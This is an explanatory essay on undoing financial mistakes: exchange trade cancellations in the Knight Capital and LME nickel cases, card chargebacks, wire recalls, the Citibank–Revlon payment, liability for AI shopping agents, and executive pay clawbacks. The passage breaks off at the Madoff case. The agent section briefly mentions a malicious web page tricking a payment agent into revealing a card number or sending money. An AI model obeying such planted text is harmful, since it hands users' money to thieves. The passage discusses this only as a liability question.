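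If the price had fallen further, to $40, the dealer would have gained from the cancellation. But exchanges cancel purchases that were too cheap, and the price has usually recovered by the time they rule.

Cancelling both trades spares the dealer but leaves the new buyer with nothing, and the buyer may have promised the units to somebody else. In 2010 four firms, including Knight, asked the SEC to have exchanges change the price of a mistaken trade instead of cancelling it. As the fourth row shows, the dealer would lose the same $1,900 as in the second row, but the loss would be fixed at once and wouldn't grow if the price rose. The SEC approved the cancellation rules anyway, as a first step that it did not want to delay.

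### Nickel on 7 and 8 March 2022

Many nickel traders on the London Metal Exchange (LME) buy and sell the metal for delivery in three months. A trader can sell nickel it does not yet have, hoping to buy it more cheaply later, and loses money if the price rises. Prices rose sharply from Friday 4 March 2022. The prices and nearly all the times below come from the *Final Notice* (2025), which sets out the case of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) against the LME.

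| London time | Price per tonne | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1:00 a.m. | Just under $30,000 | Electronic trading opened |
| Monday 1:14 p.m. | $46,850 | LME managers discussed a suspension that day but decided to wait |
| Monday 6:59 p.m. | $50,300 | Electronic trading closed |
| Tuesday 4:49 a.m. | $60,000 | Staff in Hong Kong switched off the price bands |
| Tuesday 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 | The price peaked |
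| Tuesday 6:33 a.m. | $80,010 | The price fell back |
| Tuesday 8:15 a.m. | No trading | The LME suspended nickel trading |
| Tuesday 12:05 p.m. | No trading | The LME cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight |

The exchange's price bands rejected trades at extreme prices, but staff would let a trade through if the trader called to confirm it was intentional. The Hong Kong team thought its job was to make sure that genuine trades could go ahead. Traders were calling to complain, so the team widened the bands several times and finally switched them off. The managers in London were off duty, and the team had no instructions to wake them and didn't do so.

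The price rise strained the members' finances. LME Clear, the exchange's clearing house, buys from every seller and sells to every buyer, so it bears the loss if a member can't pay. It therefore collects margin, a deposit that members have to top up when prices move against them. A member whose client had sold 1,000 tonnes at $30,000 a tonne would face a loss of $50 million at a price of $80,000. On Monday morning LME Clear asked for a record $5.1 billion in margin. Several members paid late, and one still hadn't paid by the end of the day.

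If Tuesday morning's trades had stood, LME Clear would have had to base its next margin call on them. According to the Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP & Anor v The London Metal Exchange & Anor* (2024), that call would have been about $19.75 billion, nearly four times Monday's record. Members normally have an hour to pay a call made during the day. The LME feared that several would default together, and its chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, cancelled the trades.

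He chose which trades to cancel by time instead of price, which partly solved the problem of the half position. A dealer who bought nickel on the exchange at $60,000 that morning and resold it there at $75,000 had both trades cancelled and lost only the profit. If the LME had cancelled only trades above $70,000, the dealer would have been left with the nickel bought at $60,000 and no buyer for it. But a dealer who had resold the nickel under a private contract outside the LME could still owe it, and could not buy replacement metal on the exchange until trading resumed on 16 March. Cancelling everything since midnight also cancelled trades made at prices close to Monday's.

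### Elliott, Jane Street and the regulator

Elliott, an investment fund group, had bought options to purchase nickel at between $23,000 and $27,000 a tonne, so it stood to make a large profit by selling that morning. Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street both went to court. Elliott put its lost profit at $456 million, and Jane Street put its own at $15 million.

Elliott argued that the LME had no power to cancel the trades, had given the firm no chance to object, and had acted irrationally. It said that the LME had not investigated why the price was rising or worked out when the market had become disorderly, and that Chamberlain did not know his staff had switched off the price bands.

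Elliott also warned of "an absence of trade certainty prior to settlement" on other exchanges too (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*). Jane Street wanted exchanges to respect trades made in good faith and cancel them only after rigorous analysis.

The LME relied on a rule that lets it cancel any trade "where the Exchange considers it appropriate", which traders accept as a condition of using the market. Two High Court judges held in *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (2023) that the cancellation was lawful. Elliott appealed and lost in October 2024, while Jane Street did not appeal. The Court of Appeal noted that the law requires the LME to be able to cancel trades after an extreme price movement over a short period, as City AM's *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* reports.

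Unlike the High Court, the appeal judges decided that Elliott's trades counted as property under human rights law. But they also decided that the exchange's power to cancel the trades had limited Elliott's rights from the start, as Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains. The cancellation therefore took away nothing Elliott was entitled to keep. This mattered because UK law protects exchanges from paying damages for what they do as regulators unless they breach human rights or act in bad faith, which Elliott did not allege.

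This is logical, but if the exchange can cancel any trade when it thinks fit, and every trader has accepted that, no trade is certain until it settles. The court decided only whether the LME had acted lawfully, so its ruling leaves open whether another exchange would be wise to write its rules the same way.

In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9,245,900, after a 30% discount for settling. The fine was for failing, between 2018 and 2022, to prepare for extreme price swings, not for cancelling the trades. But the FCA found that the price could not have risen so far so fast if the price bands had worked as designed. It put more of the blame on very large positions that traders held outside the exchange, which the LME could not see.

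The LME therefore cancelled other people's trades because of disorder that its own staff had made worse. Its senior managers did not learn until around 9 March, the day after the cancellation, that the bands had been off. The LME had also kept no reliable record of how the staff had changed the bands, and for months it could not give the FCA a full account. These failures don't prove that the cancellation was wrong, because the margin problem was real whatever had caused it, but they suggest that the LME should have had to check its own systems before deciding who would pay.

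### Why one set of trades stood

Most of Knight's mistaken trades stood, while the London Metal Exchange cancelled nickel trades that were deliberate. A rule based on intent would leave every buyer wondering whether the seller might later claim a mistake, because buyers can't see what a seller intends. When the SEC approved the 2010 rules, it described the traditional test as whether the price was so far from the market that the parties should have been on notice. That is why trades in Wizzard at $5 were cancelled and trades in Harley-Davidson at $38 stood.

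The nickel price was plainly abnormal too, but the LME cancelled trades because of how they would affect everyone else, not because the buyers and sellers ought to have known better. Under the US rules, by contrast, more trades stand when an event affects many stocks. That makes some sense for shares, which people resell quickly. In nickel, the trades set the price for margin calls on every open position, so letting them stand could have harmed firms that hadn't traded that morning.

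Experts at the time thought Knight's loss worried regulators more than the flash crash of 2010, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Better Markets cites. But Knight was a single firm with five days to find money, while in London many firms together would have had to find nearly $20 billion within hours.

Elliott's profit also depended on those firms paying. If several had defaulted and LME Clear had run short, Elliott might not have received all of the $456 million. No one can test this now, because the cancellation prevented the margin calls. The size of those calls and the late payments on Monday are good evidence of strain, but they don't prove that members would have failed.

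Cancelling trades because they endanger the market treats traders unequally. Traders who had sold nickel they didn't own were spared the highest prices because so many of them might fail together, while those who had bet on a rise lost their profits. A single firm that made a bad bet of the same size would probably have had to pay.

Fixed rules avoid this kind of favour. The SEC had cut back the exchanges' discretion after the flash crash, and in 2012 it refused to bend the new rules for Knight. As a result, Knight's owners lost most of their company over small price errors. Discretion suits an emergency that nobody foresaw, but its results depend on what the people in charge know in the first few hours. A reasonable compromise would be to set rules beforehand for as much as possible, including who decides, how far back they can go, and what evidence of danger they need, and to leave the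 rest to discretion.

### When a firm's own trading agent malfunctions

A firm whose trading software goes wrong should assume that its trades will stand, so it should stop the software before trying to understand the fault. Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router was still trading, and the firm lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute. The SEC found that the staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

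Knight also made the fault worse by trying to undo it, because restoring an earlier version is safe only if that version works. Its staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, presumably because they suspected it, and Power Peg then started there as well.

From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Acting on them could have prevented the disaster, but nobody did. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. Staff could watch the positions grow on a screen that didn't show the limits or give automatic warnings.

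A program that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have caught the fault quickly, because 212 orders had become millions. This check would be less useful for an AI agent that chooses its own trades, because there may be no customer's order to compare them with. Such an agent has more need of a limit on its total position that blocks further orders automatically and is outside the agent's control.

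Once the software has stopped, the firm can ask for a review of the trades at extreme prices, but it shouldn't wait for an answer before dealing with the other trades. Knight's router ran for 45 minutes. With a 30-minute deadline for requesting a review, a firm that waited until its software had stopped would be too late for trades from the first 15 minutes, unless the exchanges reviewed them on their own initiative.

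The nickel case shows that even an agent that works properly can make a good trade at an extraordinary price, use the proceeds for something else, and then lose the trade four hours later. The firm should record which trades depend on which others, so it can see within minutes what it owes if one is cancelled. It could also make the agent treat profits from extreme prices as provisional, and place both halves of a linked trade on the same exchange where possible. It shouldn't rely on the exchange's safeguards to catch its own errors. The LME designed its price bands partly to stop rogue algorithms, and they were off for more than three hours.

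## Reversing a payment

Exchange officials can cancel a bad trade because the shares and the money haven't changed hands yet. With a payment, the money has usually gone by the time anyone spots the mistake, and the seller may have shipped the goods. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard allow chargebacks, in which the payer's bank takes the money back from the merchant, who can then dispute the reversal. Wires, instant payments and stablecoins (blockchain tokens meant to match the value of a currency such as the dollar) have no equivalent, so the payer mostly has to ask for the money back.

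### A card dispute from start to finish

A card payment passes from the issuer, the bank that gave the cardholder the card, to the acquirer, the bank that collects payments for the merchant. Federal law governs what the issuer owes the cardholder, and the card network's rules govern what the two banks owe each other, so a single dispute has two sets of deadlines.

Suppose a shopper pays $300 by credit card for an office chair that never arrives. *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, a section of Regulation Z from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets the rules for disputing the charge. She must notify the card issuer in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, but she doesn't have to complain to the merchant first. Until the issuer decides, she may withhold the $300, and the issuer may not try to collect it or report her as a late payer.

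| Stage | Usual time limit | Who is short of the $300 meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper notifies the issuer | 60 days from the statement by law, often 120 days under network rules | The issuer, or the shopper if she has paid her bill |
| Issuer investigates | 30 days to acknowledge the notice, two billing cycles (at most 90 days) to decide | The issuer |
| Issuer charges the payment back | Set by the network | The merchant |
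| Merchant sends evidence | About 30 to 45 days, depending on the network | The merchant |
| Network arbitrates | Weeks or months | The merchant or the issuer, depending on the previous round |

The merchant's evidence might be a courier's delivery record or emails in which the shopper discusses the chair. The merchant sends it to the acquirer, which passes it to the issuer. If the two banks still disagree, either can ask the network to rule, and the loser pays fees that can reach hundreds of dollars. Few people would arbitrate over a $300 chair, so the last bank to press its case tends to win small disputes.

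Regulation Z covers unauthorized charges, late deliveries, wrong quantities and goods sent to the wrong place. It excludes complaints about the quality of goods that the shopper accepted. If a chair arrives and wobbles, the shopper has to rely on the card network's rules, which cover defective goods, or on other legal rights.

Once the issuer's deadline for investigating has passed, it can't take back a credit it gave for the error, even if new evidence shows that the chair arrived. A network dispute can last past that deadline, so the issuer can lose to the merchant and have no way to bill the shopper. The issuer may still reverse its credit if the merchant has also refunded her, because otherwise she would be paid twice.

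Debit cards fall under Regulation E, which governs electronic transfers from bank accounts. It covers unauthorised payments and wrong amounts but not undelivered goods, so a debit cardholder whose chair never arrives depends on the network's rules. For covered errors, the consumer may give notice by phone within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error, according to Temenos' *Error Resolutions Under Regulation E*.

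In a debit dispute, the consumer's own money is missing, so the bank has to act faster. A bank that needs more than 10 business days to investigate, or 20 for a new account, generally has to give provisional credit (Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*). The consumer can spend that credit freely, though the bank may hold back up to $50 if it reasonably believes that an unauthorised transfer occurred (Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers*). The investigation can then last 45 days, or 90 for a debit card purchase. If the bank finds no error, it can take the credit back, so a consumer who has spent it may be left short of money.

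### Why merchants put up with it

Merchants usually bear the loss when goods don't arrive or when a thief uses a stolen card number at an online shop that made no extra identity check. Issuers usually bear it when the thief gets past the issuer's online identity check or uses a counterfeit card at a chip terminal. By law, a credit cardholder can lose at most $50 to unauthorised charges, and the networks generally waive even that.

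It seems fair that a merchant should refund a customer for a chair it never sent. It's less obvious that it should bear the loss when someone uses a stolen card number, since it cannot know who is typing. But a merchant has to accept the card network's rules to take cards, and chargebacks also bring it customers. A shopper who has never heard of a furniture shop will risk $300 there if her bank can get the money back. The merchant also knows the rules beforehand and can add the cost to its prices, which answers much of the worry about reversals that arrive at unpredictable rates.

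The right to dispute also lets a buyer keep the chair and get a refund by claiming that it never arrived or that someone else bought it. In 2016, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City estimated chargebacks at between six and seven cents for every $100 of Visa and Mastercard sales, across a large sample of US merchants. That total included honest complaints, so false ones must have cost those merchants less. Any one shop's losses may differ greatly from the average, and online selling has grown a lot since. Many of the much higher estimates of abuse come from companies that sell protection against it.

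An issuer can check a claim by comparing the purchase with the cardholder's earlier ones, or the delivery address with her home address. It can ask for a police report but can't reject the claim merely because she refuses to provide one. Visa also has a programme for finding online purchases that a cardholder took part in but now reports as fraud. Since October 2025 it has checked US transactions for this automatically when they go through its authentication service. A merchant with a good record of a customer's past orders can therefore win some disputes it used to lose, but a shop that has sold to the customer only once has little history to show.

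### Wires and instant payments

Once the recipient's bank has accepted a wire transfer, the sender's bank can't take it back on its own. It can send a recall request, but under US commercial law the transfer is cancelled only if the recipient's bank agrees. Even then, the recipient's bank may cancel only in certain cases, such as a duplicate payment, a wrong recipient or too large an amount. It will usually want an indemnity, a promise by the sender's bank to cover any loss if the return turns out to be wrong. Without one, it could return the money and still owe it to its own customer.

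Instant payments leave even less time. On FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, the money reaches the recipient within seconds at any hour, and the payment is final. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient may already have spent it. By contrast, a traditional wire that arrives on Friday afternoon may sit in the account over the weekend.

If the payment was fraudulent, the police may be able to get the recipient's account frozen. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) describes a team that contacts the recipient's bank and, if the money has been moved to another bank, contacts that one too.

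| FBI freezing requests in 2025 | Incidents | Amount frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Payments within the US | 3,574 | $507.0 million |
| International payments | 326 | $172.0 million |
| Total | 3,900 | $679.0 million |

Thieves tried to take $1.164 billion in these cases, and the banks froze 58% of it. That is the best official figure, but it is probably too optimistic for the average victim. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* explains that the FBI forwards a case to the recipient's bank only if it meets certain criteria, and the average attempted theft was about $300,000. Among victims aged 60 or over, the banks froze about half of the money.

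Freezing stolen money does not return it to the victim. In a March 2025 case, a Missouri home buyer sent more than $1.3 million to a false account after getting an email that seemed to come from the title company. The bank froze the account in time, but other victims had also paid into it. Its owner was himself the victim of a different scam, whose organisers had told him to send $1 million to Hong Kong. Someone, possibly a court, still has to work out who owns the money.

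The FBI advises victims to call their bank immediately, ask for a recall and an indemnity, and file a complaint with full transaction details whatever the amount. Its examples suggest that it matters who asks. In August 2025, a couple's lawyers contacted the recipient's bank about a stolen payment of more than $449,000, without success. The FBI then asked the same bank and learned that the whole amount was on hold.

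### Repaying the victim instead

Since 7 October 2024, UK banks have had to repay many people whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer to another UK account, even if the banks don't recover the money. The limit was initially £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank generally has to pay within five business days, though it can pause that period to ask questions. It then splits the cost equally with the bank that received the money.

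This is compensation, because the fraudster still has the money and the banks' customers eventually cover the loss. The best argument for it is that the two banks split each loss equally, which gives the recipient's bank a good reason to watch for fraud. That bank opened the fraudster's account and is often the only one able to see that a new customer receives large sums from strangers and empties the account within minutes.

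The rule also gives payers less reason to be careful, so banks are allowed to deduct up to £100 from a claim and to refuse customers who were grossly negligent. Neither exception applies to vulnerable customers. Banks may also take longer to let honest payments through. The rule doesn't cover disputes with a genuine seller, so somebody who pays a real shop by bank transfer and is sent the wrong refrigerator can't claim under it.

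### Citibank's $900 million mistake

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders behind a loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company. Instead, it sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan. Staff had to change three settings in the bank's software to keep the principal from going out, but they changed only one. The three people who approved the payment all believed that one setting was enough.

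Citibank found the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but fund managers who had received about $500 million refused. Normally a person who receives money by mistake has to return it. Under an exception in New York law called discharge for value, a creditor can keep money it is owed if it didn't know about the mistake and hadn't caused it by deception.

In February 2021, Judge Jesse Furman ruled for the lenders. The payments matched what Revlon owed them to the cent. He found that the lenders had honestly believed Revlon was repaying early, since it seemed almost unthinkable that a major bank would send so much money by accident. He also relied on the argument that wire transfers should be final.

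In September 2022, a federal appeals court reversed the result for two reasons. First, the exception protects only a creditor whose debt is already due, and the loan wasn't due until 2023. Second, the lenders had many reasons to be suspicious. Nobody had sent the notice the contract required before an early repayment, Revlon was short of money, and its loan was trading far below face value. A careful lender would have called Citibank and learned of the mistake.

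The appeals court seems right. The lenders probably acted in good faith, but they could easily have checked, and they had given up nothing new in return for the money. Someone who sells a car and ships it after the payment arrives has a much better claim to keep the money. The reversal mattered a great deal to Citibank because Revlon had gone bankrupt in June 2022, so the bank might have recovered little from the company instead.

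Citibank could prove within a day what it had sent, to whom, and by what mistake, but it took two years to win a ruling that it could recover the money recipients had not returned. After a court ruled against Citibank in 2021, lawyers began adding clauses to loan agreements that require lenders to return mistaken payments, which is much cheaper than a lawsuit.

### When an AI agent buys the wrong thing

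Suppose a user gives an AI agent access to a bank account and asks it to buy a water filter, and it buys the wrong one. Under Regulation E, the payment is almost certainly authorised, even though the user didn't choose that filter.

The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiates "without actual authority" and from which the consumer gets no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave a card, PIN or other means of access, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. According to the official commentary, if she gives access to someone such as a relative or co-worker, who then goes beyond what she allowed, she "is fully liable" for the transfers.

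Unlike a relative or a co-worker, an AI agent isn't a person under the regulation, which defines a person as a human being or an organisation. But this doesn't seem to help the consumer. If the agent is merely her tool, she made the payment herself. If the company that runs the agent made the payment, she gave that company access, and the exclusion applies. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, also concludes that the user is generally responsible, even when an agent does something she didn't intend.

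Under Regulation Z, the test for credit cards is slightly different: whether the buyer had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", as determined by state law. Apparent authority depends largely on what the merchant could reasonably believe. If a user privately tells an agent to spend no more than $1,000, and the agent spends $1,200 with a card she supplied, the shop has no way of knowing about the limit.

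The law is less clear when someone attacks the agent. Transfers by a thief who got a card or PIN by fraud are unauthorised, so a consumer should have protection if a malicious web page tricks her agent into revealing her card number. If the page instead tricks the agent into sending a payment, the thief never has the card number, and a bank could argue that the agent had her permission to pay. The definition of an unauthorised transfer doesn't clearly settle this. Banks can't use a consumer's negligence to decide what she owes, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. She keeps her protection if she is careless with a PIN, but she can lose that protection if she deliberately gives the PIN to an agent.

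A user whose agent misbehaves should therefore tell the bank at once that the agent may no longer make payments. Switching the agent off in its own app may stop it, but doesn't end her liability the way notifying the bank does.

The card networks also mostly hold cardholders responsible for what their agents buy. Visa published a framework for agent purchases on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* quotes a rule that makes cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The same rules require instructions from the cardholder and an identity check. Newer rules from 24 October 2026 keep the responsibility on the cardholder and add no new way to dispute an agent's purchase, according to *Agentic Commerce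 Regulation in 2026* by Chargeflow, though the company sells chargeback services to merchants.

As of April 2026, Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention agents, which it handled through separate products such as Agent Pay, according to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, another law firm's analysis. American Express has gone furthest to protect cardholders. It has committed to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*.

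One argument for Visa's approach is that the merchant did nothing wrong. It sold the filter the agent ordered at the listed price. If cardholders could refuse to pay for any purchase by saying the agent had misunderstood, a dishonest buyer could order whatever he liked and blame the software, and the merchant would have no records to contradict him.

But the cardholder often can't prevent the mistake either. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* gives an example from Goodwin's lawyers in which an agent books a flight on the right route, within budget and from an approved seller, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck bags. Limits on price or seller would not have prevented this. The company that built the agent could have designed it to account for connection times, so it seems the best candidate to pay. Whether it must depends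 largely on its contract with the user, and Goodwin thinks most of the legal risk lies there.

Better records would help settle these arguments, though not always in the user's favour. According to AlgeriaTech News, Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, a system that stores the user's identity, the instructions and the result in a record that nobody can alter undetected. The record would show that the agent disobeyed if the user had asked for a connection of at least two hours, but that it followed instructions if she had asked only for a cheap flight.

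### A $1,200 mistake paid three ways

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a refrigerator for a gap 30 inches wide. The agent orders one 36 inches wide for $1,200 from a shop whose page gave the correct width, and the user notices the next morning. The table shows what he can do, and what would happen if the shop were a fraud and never delivered anything.

| Payment | Deadline | Who decides | Wrong refrigerator, honest shop | Nothing ever arrives |
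|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The shop's return period. For a dispute, 60 days from the statement by law, often longer under network rules | The shop, then the issuer, and the network if the banks disagree | Refund under the return policy. A dispute would probably fail | Probably a full refund |
| Wire | Ask for a recall the same day. There is no period in which the bank must return the money | The recipient's bank, and usually the shop | Refund only if the shop agrees or its policy allows it | Money back only if a bank freezes it in time |
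| Stablecoin | The shop's return period | The shop | Refund only if the shop agrees or its policy allows it | Probably lost |

If the shop is honest, the method of payment makes little difference. The refrigerator matches the shop's description and went where the agent had it sent, so the user has no good ground for a card dispute. He should cancel the order before it ships or return the refrigerator, and he may have to pay for the return. The law can help in some industries. According to TinyFish, a flight that an agent books directly with an airline can generally be cancelled free of charge within 24 hours if departure is more than a week away. This helps only if the user checks the booking within a day.

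When a shop turns out to be fraudulent, a buyer's chance of getting the money back depends almost entirely on how they paid. Someone who used a credit card can dispute the charge and leave the shop's bank to recover the money from the shop. Someone who wired the money has to hope that it is still in the account, and $1,200 is far less than the sums the FBI usually asks banks to freeze. A police report is still worth filing, since other victims may have paid into the same account.

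Stablecoin payments are the hardest to recover. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website without human help. x402 settles the payment instantly and gives nobody a right to reverse it. The company that issues a stablecoin can often freeze tokens, but it usually does so only at the request of a court or the police. The operators of some blockchains have also frozen stolen funds, but they are unlikely to do so for a purchase as small as a refrigerator. The user could still sue the shop if he can find it.

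An operator who lets an agent shop with sellers it has never dealt with should have it pay by credit card and should build the spending limit into the payment itself instead of relying on the agent's instructions. In a system that the payments company Stripe built with OpenAI, the agent gets a token that works only at one shop and for one total. If the user has approved $900 at that shop, a $1,200 payment fails and nobody has to reverse it. The limit wouldn't stop the agent from buying a $900 refrigerator that is too wide, so a person should check the order while the shop will still cancel it.

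## Recovering money after it has been paid out

A cardholder usually has a few months to dispute a payment. A clawback, the recovery of money from the person who received it, can come years later, after the recipient has paid tax on the money and perhaps spent it. Citibank's attempted clawback from Revlon's lenders relied on the general duty to return a mistaken payment. US law has more specific rules for executives whose bonuses depended on inaccurate company accounts and for people who took money out of a business before it went bankrupt, and many of those who have to pay did nothing wrong.

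### Executive bonuses based on wrong accounts

The two main US rules for recovering executive pay apply when a company has to restate its accounts, meaning it must correct figures it has already published. Congress passed the first, Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in 2002, after frauds at companies such as Enron. OpenJurist's *15 USC 7243* reproduces its text. The SEC adopted the second, Rule 10D-1, in October 2022 under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* explains it for smaller companies.

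| | Section 304 | Rule 10D-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must repay | The chief executive and chief financial officer | Anyone who was an executive officer at any time in the period that the bonus rewarded, including people who have since left |
| Trigger | A restatement that results from misconduct | A restatement for a material error, or for a smaller one that would distort this year's accounts if the company corrected it there or left it alone |
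| Fault | Someone must have misbehaved | Irrelevant |
| Pay covered | Pay received in the 12 months after the company first published the wrong accounts | Pay received in the three full financial years before the company had to restate |
| Sum | All bonuses, incentive pay and share awards, plus profits from selling the company's shares | The excess over what the executive would have received on the correct figures, before tax |
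| Who enforces it | The SEC | The company, which an exchange can delist if it doesn't |

According to vLex, a federal court in Texas agreed with the SEC in *SEC v. Baker* (2012) that chief executives and finance chiefs owe the money under Section 304 even if the misconduct was someone else's.

Suppose a chief executive's bonus is 2% of net income. Her company reports net income of $50 million and pays her $1 million, then restates the figure to $30 million, which would have earned her $600,000. Rule 10D-1 requires the company to recover the $400,000 difference. If she paid 40% tax on the bonus, she kept only $240,000 of the excess, but she still owes the full $400,000. She has to try to recover the other $160,000 through her own taxes, and the company is not allowed to reimburse her.

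If misconduct caused the error, the SEC could instead use Section 304 to claim the whole $1 million and any profit she made on the company's shares in those 12 months. That is closer to a penalty than recovery under Rule 10D-1, which only reduces her pay to what it should have been.

The amount she has to return depends on the bonus formula as well as the size of the error. If she had been promised a flat $1 million for any net income above $40 million, she would have to return all of it. If the target had been $25 million, she would owe nothing. Bonuses tied to the share price are harder to recalculate, because the company has to estimate what the price would have been if investors had seen the correct figures.

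Rule 10D-1 applies to pay from the three completed fiscal years before a company concludes that it must restate its accounts. A company that uses calendar years and reaches that conclusion in November 2026 has to look at pay for 2023, 2024 and 2025. If it reaches the conclusion in January 2027, the 2023 bonus is no longer covered. A board could be tempted to wait, so the rule uses the date when the board should reasonably have reached the conclusion, if that is earlier. The rule covers only pay received on or after 2 October 2023, according to the Daily Journal's *Compensation clawbacks*.

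### How much companies have recovered

The rule applied to innocent executives at the department-store chain Macy's. One employee made a mistake in recording delivery costs and then hid it with deliberate errors, which reached $151 million over three years, according to CFO Brew's *Macy's retracts over USD600k in executive compensation bonuses* (2025). This inflated the earnings figure behind the 2023 bonuses by about $81 million, so executives received $609,613 too much (Fortune, 2025). They had repaid $257,520 by 1 April 2025, about a year after getting the bonuses. The employee who hid the costs had left the company, and the clawback policy covered only senior officers.

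Few other companies have recovered anything. Olga Usvyatsky, who writes the newsletter Deep Quarry, counts the boxes that companies tick on the front of their annual reports. The National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) gives her figures for 2024 and 2025, and Ervine's *Clawbacks* (2026) gives those for 2026.

| Period | Companies correcting past accounts | Companies that checked whether executives owed money | Clawbacks |
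|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 289 | 53 | 2 |
| 2025 | 235 | 90 | 8 |
| First half of 2026 | 142 | 57 | 4 |

Of 200 checks, 14 led to clawbacks, or 7%. *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (Ervine, 2026) reports that Mark Borges of the consultancy Compensia found 19 clawbacks in 118 reported results. He also read the proxy statements that companies send to shareholders, which may be why he found more. The total recovered was $9.8 million and the median was $193,000. The numbers are low partly because a company that restated in 2024 had only a few months of covered pay to examine.

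The SEC's rule may do more by making executives careful than by getting money back. A study described in the University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting, not executive pay* (2025) found that affected companies strengthened their financial reporting, and that their share prices rose by about 1% to 2% around the SEC's main announcements about the rule. The price rise reflects what investors expected, though, so it is weak evidence that accounts later became more accurate.

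Critics object to recovering pay over small errors. Panellists at a 2025 SEC roundtable said that such corrections often depend on judgement and that executives face years of uncertainty over their pay, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Rethinking Compensation Disclosure*. *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful* (2025) argues that Congress authorised a much narrower rule. But an executive who received $400,000 too much has the same windfall whether accountants call the error large or small. Some companies also tied more of the chief executive's pay to measures that the rule covers, the University at Buffalo (2025) reports from the same study, although one would expect nervous executives to demand more fixed salary, which companies don't have to claw back.

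On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed to remove the boxes and some of the related disclosures. Companies would still have to recover the pay, according to Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) estimates that most companies would first have to follow the change in 2029 if the SEC adopts it in 2027. Outsiders would then find it much harder to produce counts like the ones above, just as the rule begins to cover a full three years of pay.

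Companies have recovered much larger sums outside Rule 10D-1. In a survey of large companies, 64% could recover pay for fraud or misconduct without any restatement (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Clawback Provisions that Go Beyond SEC Requirements are Prevalent Among Large-Cap Companies*, 2024). McDonald's got back $105 million from Steve Easterbrook, a former chief executive whom it accused of lying about relationships with employees. BP took more than $40 million from Bernard Looney, mostly by cancelling share awards it had not yet handed over (Intelligize, *Companies Going Above and Beyond Clawback Requirements*). Cancelling an award is much easier than collecting cash from someone who has left, and a company that pays bonuses over several years has unpaid awards it can cancel.

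### Payments before a bankruptcy

When a US company goes bankrupt, a trustee may collect its property and share it among the people it owes. The trustee can also take back some payments the company made before the bankruptcy.

The first kind is a preference, a payment that lets one creditor do better than the others. Suppose a bakery owes $100,000 each to its flour supplier and its landlord, and has $100,000 left. It pays the supplier in full and files for bankruptcy a month later. If the payment stood, the landlord would get nothing. The trustee can take the $100,000 back and split it equally between the two, so each gets $50,000, or $35,000 if the lawyers cost $30,000. The trustee can recover payments made in the 90 days before the filing, or in the year before it if the recipient was an insider such as a director or a relative of the owner.

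The supplier may have to return the payment even though it was owed the money and acted in good faith. The rule is meant to stop creditors from racing to empty a failing company. But if every payment from a struggling customer were in doubt, suppliers would refuse to deal with such customers, which could put them out of business. A supplier can therefore keep payments made in the ordinary course of business, and can deduct the value of goods it delivered on credit after the payment from what it has to return.

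The second kind is a fraudulent transfer, which may involve no fraud despite its name. It covers transfers meant to keep property from creditors, and transfers that an insolvent company makes for much less than the property is worth. Under federal law, the trustee can challenge transfers made up to two years before the bankruptcy filing. The trustee can also use state law, which commonly goes back four years.

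Good faith does matter here. Suppose the bakery, already insolvent, sells a van worth $50,000 to the owner's cousin for $5,000. The trustee can recover the van, but if the cousin acted honestly, he has a right to get back the $5,000 he paid. If he has already sold the van at a fair price to a stranger who knew nothing about the bakery, the stranger keeps it, and the trustee must claim the van's value from the cousin. The law protects honest recipients only up to the value they gave.

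### The Madoff liquidation

Bernard Madoff, a New York investment manager, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying withdrawals out of other customers' deposits. When the FBI arrested him on 11 December 2008, his customers' statements showed about $65 billion, almost all of it invented. They had lost between $17 billion and $20 billion of their own money, depending on who is counted.

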